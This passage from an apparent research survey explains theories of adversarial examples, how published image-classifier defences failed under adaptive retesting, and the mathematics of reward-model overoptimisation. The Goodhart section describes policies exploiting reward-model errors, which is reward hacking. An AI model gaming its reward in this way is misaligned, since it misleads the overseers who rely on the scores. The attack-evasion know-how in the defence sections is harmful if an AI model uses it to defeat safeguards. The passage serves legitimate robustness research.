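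A small change might make a picture very slightly more deer-like in a way that people could in principle see. Gabriel Goh showed in 2019 that such leakage accounts for a little of the accuracy with random classes. The shifted version also guards against this, because the visible content of each picture consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this with a control in which they generated the changes using an adversarially trained network. The fresh network learned the visible content, gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the test photographs and classified only 5.8% correctly.

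### Errors without useful features

Not every adversarial example works through a useful feature. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran produced some that don't by searching for changes that fool one network while a group of identically trained networks still gives the original label. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test, training on relabelled pictures of this kind gave accuracy close to chance, at 11.3% with random classes and 7.8% with shifted ones. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0% and 33.4%. Ilyas and colleagues accept that examples like Nakkiran's exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

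How common each kind is depends on how large a change the attack is allowed to make. For every network they attacked, Crawford and colleagues trained four more with the same architecture but different random starting weights. They measured how far a change moved the average output of those four, as a fraction of the typical difference between two clean pictures of the classes involved. A score near 1 means the change also moves the other networks to the new class. Changes that score near 0 fool only the network they target, and the paper calls these *adversarial bugs*.

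For a standard network on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, and so counted as bugs, when each value could change by up to 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual limit of 8/255. Bugs therefore matter mainly when the changes are very small. When the limit is large enough to alter the shared features, successful attacks nearly always alter them. For an adversarially trained network, bugs made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255, and the share dropped to 3.5% only at 32/255.

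The score counts anything that fools the sibling networks as a feature of the data, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between the two kinds of adversarial example by applying to both the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that the networks had seen in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, as real image content would. Those built to fool a single network kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

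One training method also affects the two kinds differently, which suggests that they are separate weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy there from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared features stayed at about 3/255, while adversarial training raised it to about 13/255.

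Another objection is that non-robust features may be useful only in training that uses labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the robust dataset and the control dataset with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned, and compared its accuracy with the accuracy after training on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, training on the robust pictures gave at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy with every method. Training on the control pictures, whose labels depend on non-robust features, gave as little as 31%. On a harder set with 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 67% and 13%.

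Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. Their result also allows a weaker reading, because each control picture mostly shows the random photograph from which the search started, and a method without labels is likely to learn that visible content and ignore a faint pattern on top of it. The faint patterns could still predict labels even if these methods don't pick them up, and Ilyas's experiment indicates that they do predict labels. Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "feature". Li and colleagues' retest of robustness is harder to rebut. Under a strong set of attacks with a budget of 4/255, at least one of the methods without labels had only 0.23% robust accuracy after training on the robust pictures.

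### Superposition

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that *superposition* could cause adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer of a network stores more features than it has units. Many researchers who study the inner workings of networks assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can store many more by letting their directions overlap a little. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested Elhage's suggestion further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

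When two directions overlap, activating one feature also produces a faint reading of the other. If feature *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and its direction has an inner product of *c*ᵢ with the direction of a target feature, the false reading of the target is

*a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + … ,

summed over all the other features. The network learns a negative offset that cancels small totals. In normal use few features are active and their contributions partly cancel, so the offset is enough.

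If a layer stores 100 features of equal strength in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two features (the root mean square) is at least about 0.2. Suppose every overlap is +0.2 or −0.2, and an attacker wants the network to detect a target feature that is absent. The attacker shifts each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up or down to match the sign of its overlap with the target. Each shift adds only 0.01 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.99, so the target appears almost fully present. If the shifts had random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1, and a modest offset would remove it. The sum grows as it does in the linear model with 3,072 inputs, but here the attacker shifts stored features instead of pixel values. The false readings also feed into the next layer, where they can produce more false readings.

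Gorton and Lewis used a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The model stores more features when each one is present less often, so they controlled superposition by varying the share of inputs in which a feature is present, from 100% down to 10%, across 30 trained models. They attacked each model with a change of 10% of the input's length and compared the damage with the damage to a model without superposition. Vulnerability rose as the models stored more features, except for one dip where the features had formed pairs of exactly opposite directions.

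Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis think this should weaken the trend, since inputs with fewer active features give an attacker less to exploit. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than normally trained models. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap was half as large in the adversarially trained model. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters.

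In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, not whether changing superposition affects robustness. Nobody has a way to raise or lower superposition in a network trained on photographs, or to measure it directly. They took versions of ResNet18, an image network, that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths. On each they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features in a large learned dictionary. With the same number of features allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation.

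The ResNet18 result fits both the non-robust-feature account and the account based on overlapping features. A network that has stopped using thousands of fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so its activations should be easier to reconstruct whether or not overlap made it vulnerable.

In the last stage of the network, clean pictures activated 126 dictionary features on average, pictures altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and pictures altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. An attack through many small overlaps would produce the multi-step increase, but so might any input unlike the autoencoder's training data.

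### The dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of inputs that a network confidently puts in one class, which for most of their tests means with a probability above 0.9. They sample this class region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident enough. Then they estimate in how many directions the samples spread out. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main axes, the *participation ratio* is

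(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variance in *k* directions and none in the others gives exactly *k*.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the class regions have about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072. Real photographs of one class have about 10 dimensions by the same measure and about 20 by a second measure based on distances between neighbouring samples. The mismatch also appears in CLIP, which takes larger images and is trained to match them with text rather than sort them into fixed classes. Its regions have more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, and they are just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Nearly all of the sampled images look like noise to a person.

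A simple model connects dimension with vulnerability. Let the class region be an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in a cube with *D* dimensions and sides from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 per coordinate in squared distance. In the *D* − *d* directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces that difference, which gives the first term. In the other *d* directions the point lies about √(*d*/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance of *R*, so only the excess remains. In a simulation with *D* = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

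The researchers then measured 18 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions lay farther from random points. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions, more than ten times as many as photographs have. In their smallest class regions, such as an 80-dimensional region for deer, some samples started to look like the right animal.

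This is only a correlation, because none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Adversarial training, the main method in that ranking, may lower the dimension and raise robustness independently. The sampling method also links the two measurements. If the region lies close to every noise image, the search stops almost at once and the samples are still nearly random noise, which spreads in almost all 3,072 directions. A short distance therefore tends to produce a high estimate of the dimension, whatever the region's true shape.

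The formula also doesn't explain why the best networks remain vulnerable. It gives a squared distance of at least 470 for *d* = 250 and at most 512 for any smaller *d*, so reducing the dimension from 250 to 20 would increase the distance itself by less than 5%. Both distances are above 21, while the usual budget of 8/255 per value allows a change of length 1.7 at most. By the formula, a 250-dimensional region should already be far out of reach, yet the most robust of the networks with published samples still fails on 29% of test images under attack. One likely reason is that an attack only has to change the label, not reach the region where the network is 90% confident.

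An experiment that changed the geometry directly would be more informative. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They train a network one layer at a time, with a penalty that controls the distance between classes relative to the distance within them in each hidden layer. Its accuracy fell more slowly under attack than that of a network with standard training. However, their main tests use small greyscale images, random noise and a one-step attack. Many networks that withstand a one-step attack fail under a longer search. Because the penalty acts on hidden layers, the experiment also doesn't directly test whether smaller class regions in image space make a network robust.

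### Why one attack fools several networks

The non-robust-feature account most directly explains why a change designed for one network often fools others. The fragile patterns are in the data, so networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, and a change that imitates one of these patterns misleads all of those networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this account by training five architectures on shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given standard training instead. Nakkiran's result also fits the account, since a new network learns nothing from the changes that don't transfer.

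Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred easily between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Training two networks on the same photographs is therefore not enough for adversarial examples to transfer easily between them. This is compatible with the explanation that adversarial examples exploit fragile patterns in the data, if each training method picks up different patterns.

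Superposition can explain transfer only if separately trained networks let the same features overlap. Similar data might lead to this, since features that rarely occur together can share directions with little interference. Gorton and Lewis trained pairs of toy models on equally sparse data, one with adversarial training and one without, and the paired models arranged their features in very similar ways. Nobody has shown that the overlaps in two large image networks are similar.

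The dimension of class regions explains even less about why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If every network's "cat" region has almost as many dimensions as image space, each network has a cat-labelled point close to any picture of a dog. But these points could lie in different directions for different networks, so a change that fools one network might not fool the others. Transfer requires the regions to overlap near real pictures, and their dimension does not determine whether they do.

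### Compatible accounts and the tests that could separate them

The three accounts describe different things and can all be true of the same network. Non-robust features concern what a network learns from its data, superposition concerns how it stores what it has learned, and the dimension of a class region describes the resulting behaviour over all possible inputs. A network could learn thousands of non-robust features, store them in overlapping directions and end up with high-dimensional class regions.

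The simple models show that each of the first two causes can make a model vulnerable without the other. The classifier for two bell-shaped clouds has no hidden layer and therefore no superposition, but it is easy to fool because one coordinate is both informative and fragile. The toy model of Gorton and Lewis has no labels and no fragile patterns in its data, and it becomes vulnerable through superposition alone. It is still unclear how much each cause contributes in networks trained on photographs, where only the relabelling experiments show directly what the attacks exploit.

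The most informative experiment would remove superposition from an image network without changing its training data. If non-robust features are the main cause, the network should stay almost as vulnerable, because the fragile patterns would still predict the labels. If superposition is the main cause, the network's robust accuracy should rise sharply without adversarial training. It may be feasible sooner to compare the overlaps in sibling networks, which differ only in their random starting weights. In Crawford's results, almost every successful attack on a standard network at the usual budget of 8/255 also affects its siblings. If the overlaps differ between siblings, superposition could explain the bugs at small budgets but could hardly explain the attacks that dominate at 8/255.

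Salvatore and colleagues also use the dimension account to argue against the non-robust features explanation. A network that merely ignored a fragile pattern would give the same answer whatever the pattern's strength, so its class regions should stay wide in that direction. They found instead that robust networks have narrower regions overall, and they argue that a loss of particular features can't explain this. Showing that the narrowing helps cause robustness would require training networks to have low-dimensional class regions without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attacking them with a full search. A network with high robust accuracy and class regions of nearly 3,072 dimensions would count strongly against the dimension account, but none of the 18 networks had both.

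## How defences for image classifiers fared when retested

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and the robust accuracy they publish depends on the attacks they tried. Since 2017, other researchers have retested published defences several at a time, often with attacks designed for each one. Robust accuracy was lower than published in nearly every case, and sometimes zero. Although one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, a defence that withstands a retest may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

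### Ten detectors

In 2017 researchers still had no reliable way to make a network classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them. Six were much weaker than believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present. One had caught 99% of the examples produced by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

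An attacker who knew the detector evaded all ten detection methods. Five of the methods gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets. The least effective ones used a second neural network as the detector. Keeping the trained detector secret hardly helped. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker trained a substitute on separate data, and attacks developed against the substitute succeeded against the real detector 98% of the time.

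Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One looked for activity in components of an image that ordinary pictures hardly use. It worked on handwritten digits because the pixels at the edge of those pictures are almost always black and the attack had changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10 there was no difference to detect. Another flagged images whose internal features looked improbable for their class, but on CIFAR-10, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example looked more probable than the original.

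The strongest detection method ran the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and flagged images for which the outputs varied. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large as they would without it, but people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked several combinations of detectors and found them not significantly harder to evade than their individual components.

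### Defences that hide the gradient

Projected gradient descent can find an adversarial example only if the gradient points towards one. A defence that makes the gradient useless can therefore look strong even though the classifier still gets the same inputs wrong.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros before the network processes the picture. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A very small change to the pixel has no effect on the row, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to search in. But raising 0.69 to 0.72, which is within the usual limit on changes to a pixel, turns the row into 1111111000, so the attacker can still change what the network receives.

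In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) checked for hidden gradients in all nine defences at one major conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker without offering a proof. Seven of them hid the gradient. Some used rounding or similar steps, some added randomness that made each gradient estimate different, and some used a chain of computation so long that the gradient vanished or grew out of control. The researchers replaced rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and averaged over many random draws where the defence was random. Six of the seven defences then failed completely and one failed partly. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

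Thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at about the usual perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the retest found 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist little else. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Accuracy fell to 0% in the retest.

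Athalye and colleagues also list signs of a hidden gradient. One is that a single-step attack does better than a longer search. Another is that an attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access. Random sampling may also find errors that the gradient search misses. Allowing larger changes to the image may not help the attack, and some images may still be classified correctly even when the changes are unlimited and the attacker could replace a cat with a picture of a dog. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own tests, where adversarial examples made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%.

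Researchers continued to overlook such signs for years. In a talk titled *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated a new defence from a leading computer-security conference. The network classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly, but 100% of a sample under its designers' attack, a clear sign that the attack was not working. Carlini changed one character in the attack's code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

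### Adaptive tests that still fell short

The obvious remedy was for designers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively, and circumvented every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

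Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to defeat the defences. Some designers had tested their defence with an attack built for an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had searched for inputs that raised a poorly chosen measure of loss. If a higher loss doesn't bring the network closer to a wrong label, even a perfect search can fail. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adapting attacks to each defence can't be fully automated.

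Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen isn't an estimate of the failure rate for the whole field. The two earlier retests are better evidence of that rate, since one covered the first papers published on detection and the other covered every qualifying paper at a conference. Together they show that published robustness figures were unreliable in those years, but not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say explicitly that some version of these techniques might help.

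### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A designer can also get a misleading result by setting up a standard attack badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how the usual cross-entropy loss can cause this. Its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the correct class leads by 200 points in the network's raw scores, every other class has a probability of at most e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero. Dividing every score by 100 makes the gradient usable again without changing any of the network's answers.

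Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image with scores *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ in descending order, it is

−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*z*₁ − *z*₃).

Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change this ratio. The loss rises to zero as the highest score among the wrong classes approaches the score of the correct class.

Croce and Hein's test, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses no gradient, so it can still work where the gradient is hidden. They ran the test on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. A version that needs slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than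 the original paper reported in all but one case, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is compatible with the view that each new defence also needs an attack designed for it.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of defences. The ranking excludes networks whose gradient is zero, networks that give random answers, and defences that solve an optimisation problem for every image, because no standard attack is reliable against these. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and the ranking then shows the lower accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 leader of March 2021, an additional attack reduced accuracy only from 66.58% to 66.56%. This suggests that the figures are fairly stable for the kinds of network the ranking admits, but it is not evidence about the excluded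 defences.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main defence without a proof that has held up under retesting. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights θ to minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ],

where ℓ is the loss and *y* the correct label. For each batch of images, the algorithm first holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to look for a harmful δ for every image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The next search starts from the adjusted network, so the network can't pass simply by memorising old attacks.

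Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so the recipe Durgule used, with 20 steps per batch, takes more than 20 times as much computation per pass through the data as ordinary training. The search also finds only an approximate maximum. If it is too weak, training may teach the network to make the search fail without making the network robust, as happened with thermometer encoding.

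Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported in 2020 that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then declines, even as it keeps rising on the training images. Stopping at the peak improved robust accuracy about as much as many proposed improvements to adversarial training did. This *robust overfitting* is consistent with theorems showing that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning.

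Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last column below gives the average drop in accuracy for the robust networks that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture.

| Test and budget | Robust networks | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy | Best ordinary network | Mean loss, same architecture |
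|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 99.50% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. The comparison with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much accuracy robust networks lose, because the best ordinary network often has a better architecture. Comparing networks with the same architecture is fairer, though the CIFAR-100 figures for that comparison come from only ten networks. One CIFAR-10 entry combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.27 points of the best ordinary network, the smallest gap in that ranking.

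### Progress on the ranking

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The leading classifier in March 2021 reached 66.56%, and the leader in Bunzel's analysis of July 2026 reached 75.28%. On ordinary test images, these two leaders scored 92.23% and 93.6%. Robust accuracy therefore rose by almost 20 points in the first three years and by about 9 in the next five. The real early gain may have been larger, since the 2018 figure comes from an older set of attacks that probably overstated robustness more.

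Judging by these figures, progress slowed after 2020 but did not stop, although Carlini describes the period as a plateau. The leading model still fails on a quarter of the test images under changes that people can hardly see. The 2021 leader already used a very large network and extra training data, and researchers have since studied how robust accuracy scales with both.

On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.94% accuracy on ordinary images, about 13 points below the best ordinary network. Attacks on ImageNet may change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-10, so the robust accuracies on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

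### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up some performance in exchange for a certificate. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and gives the image the label that the network chooses most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

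can alter the result. Here *p*_A is the top class's share of the votes, *p*_B is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations, as in the theorem about spheres.

The attacker gains votes fastest when a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the correct label from the rest, and the image moves straight towards it. After a move of length *r*, the top class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ), and the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ). The label can't change until the two shares are equal, so setting them equal and solving for *r* gives the formula.

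With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the two terms are 2.326 and −2.326, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16 in Euclidean distance. In a CIFAR-10 picture, this radius covers any change of up to about 5 brightness steps per value, which is less than the usual limit of 8. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it covers less than one step per value.

The defender can only estimate the vote shares, which limits the radius that can be certified. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More noise would increase the radius for the same votes, but σ = 0.5 is already half the full brightness range, and heavier noise makes the picture harder to recognise. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences were not yet competitive with adversarial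 training on CIFAR-10 under large changes. However, no later attack can reduce a certified figure if the proof and the vote estimates are correct.

### Purification

A purification defence tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. PixelDefend, a defence from ICLR 2018, used a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9%. A related method rebuilt each handwritten digit with a generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, so even a perfect reconstruction would have left them in place.

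Newer defences use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds enough noise to an image to mask the attacker's change, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. This process is random and takes many steps, the two properties that made earlier defences hard to test. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim found that such defences were substantially less robust to stronger attacks than previously reported. RobustBench's original rules exclude random defences, so its ranking can't show how well they work. A diffusion model can also serve as the denoiser in randomised smoothing, and the certificate then applies to the denoiser and classifier together.

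### Changes outside the budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training with a cap on how far each pixel value can move gives only limited robustness when an attacker measures distance differently. A change within the limit under one measure can exceed the limit under another. For example, a change of Euclidean length 0.5 can move a single pixel value by 127 brightness steps, far beyond a per-value limit of 8. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps produces a change more than three times as long as 0.5.

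Both budgets exclude many changes that people would ignore. A slight rotation or a shift in colour can alter thousands of pixel values by more than 8 steps while the object remains obvious. The ranking by Croce and colleagues also covers ordinary image corruptions, but it averages over them and doesn't search for the worst one.

In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The attacker may submit any image that people agree shows a bird or a bicycle, so people must judge every submission. Rando and colleagues note that some researchers have studied such unrestricted attacks, but that most of the field has kept to the narrower problem of attacks that make limited changes.

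### Whether the field has solved its simplest problem

In a position paper from February 2025, Rando and colleagues write that even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved. In another from the same month, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues write that most defences without proofs of robustness later turned out to be flawed, often under attacks that already existed when the defence appeared. They blame researchers for pursuing better benchmark numbers at the expense of rigorous tests, and warn that research on language models risks repeating the mistake.

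Carlini acknowledges that an attacker who has full access to the network and can alter every pixel at will may be too demanding a standard. Real attackers often have less access. But the 2017 detectors also failed against an attacker who had no access to the trained detector, so keeping a detector secret is weak protection on its own.

The methods that exposed weak defences for image classifiers work less well on language models. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool the classifier, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automatic attacks on language models often have success rates well below 100% even against undefended models, and that people still find better attacks by hand. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. The researchers call for simpler objectives and open models that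 others can retest.

After Carlini's talk, a questioner said that, according to the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave, some people expect text to be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might be, because text offers far fewer possible inputs. He was more concerned about how to measure whether a defence works. He said he could tell within two days for an image defence, but he doubted that anyone could do this for a language model.

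## Mathematical results on maximising an imperfect reward model

Choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest selects for the model's errors as well as for true quality. Theorists have worked out how much this selection improves true quality and when it reduces it instead. Their results depend mostly on what they assume about the errors.

### Selection on noise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with the simplest case. Let *X* be the true reward of an answer, *Z* an independent error and *X* + *Z* the proxy reward. If *X* and *Z* both follow a bell curve, an answer with proxy score *s* has an expected true reward of

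E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) · Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

The term in brackets is the proxy gain, the amount by which the score exceeds the average score. The fraction is the share of that gain that reflects higher true reward. If the error varies as much as the true reward does, that share is one half.

Suppose *X* and *Z* both have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 answers then scores about 2.5 points above average, of which 1.25 are true quality. The best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 points above average, of which 2.3 are true quality. With noise of this kind, the score rises twice as much as the true reward, but the true reward keeps rising however many answers the developer draws. Gao and colleagues did see the true reward fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise must have a different distribution or some other effect is involved.

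### The Goodhart taxonomy

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. One of them, *regressional Goodhart*, is selection on noise. Gao and colleagues apply the other three to reward models.

In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes the policy into a region where the relationship between proxy and true reward no longer holds. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more has no benefit or does harm. In *causal Goodhart*, proxy and quality are correlated only because they share a cause. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.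 In *adversarial Goodhart*, the policy manipulates the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to extremal Goodhart effects. They expect causal Goodhart effects to look much like noise, wasting effort rather than lowering true reward, and they judged that their 2022 models were not capable enough for adversarial Goodhart effects.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat, because the developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. This discount corrects the forecast but doesn't necessarily improve the choice of answer. For example, halving every answer's gain leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same answer is still chosen. To choose better, the developer would have to know which answers have noisier scores. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in data from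 ordinary answers.

### Light and heavy tails

Even independent noise can eliminate the gain from maximising an imperfect measure if extreme errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. The effect is weak if the discrepancy follows a bell curve. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

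Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, investigate whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(*tx*) · P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0,

which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Bell curves and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Power laws are heavy-tailed.

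Their first theorem states that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Such a distribution makes enormous rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above *x* is 1/*x*³, so that the starting policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A new policy that does so once in a hundred answers raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 answers adds the same 15 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Choosing rarer and larger scores can therefore make the KL penalty negligible without reducing the gain in average reward.

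With a light-tailed reward, rare, very high scores can't raise the average by much while the KL divergence stays small. If the chance of a score above *x* is e^(−*x*), scoring above 1,000 once in a hundred answers adds about 10 points to the average and requires a KL divergence of 9.9 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 answers adds about the same amount and still requires about 10 nats. The minimum for any policy that gains 10 points is about 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average of a light-tailed reward, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

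If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the starting policy, so its answers are on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. If error and quality are instead independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises expected true quality without limit.

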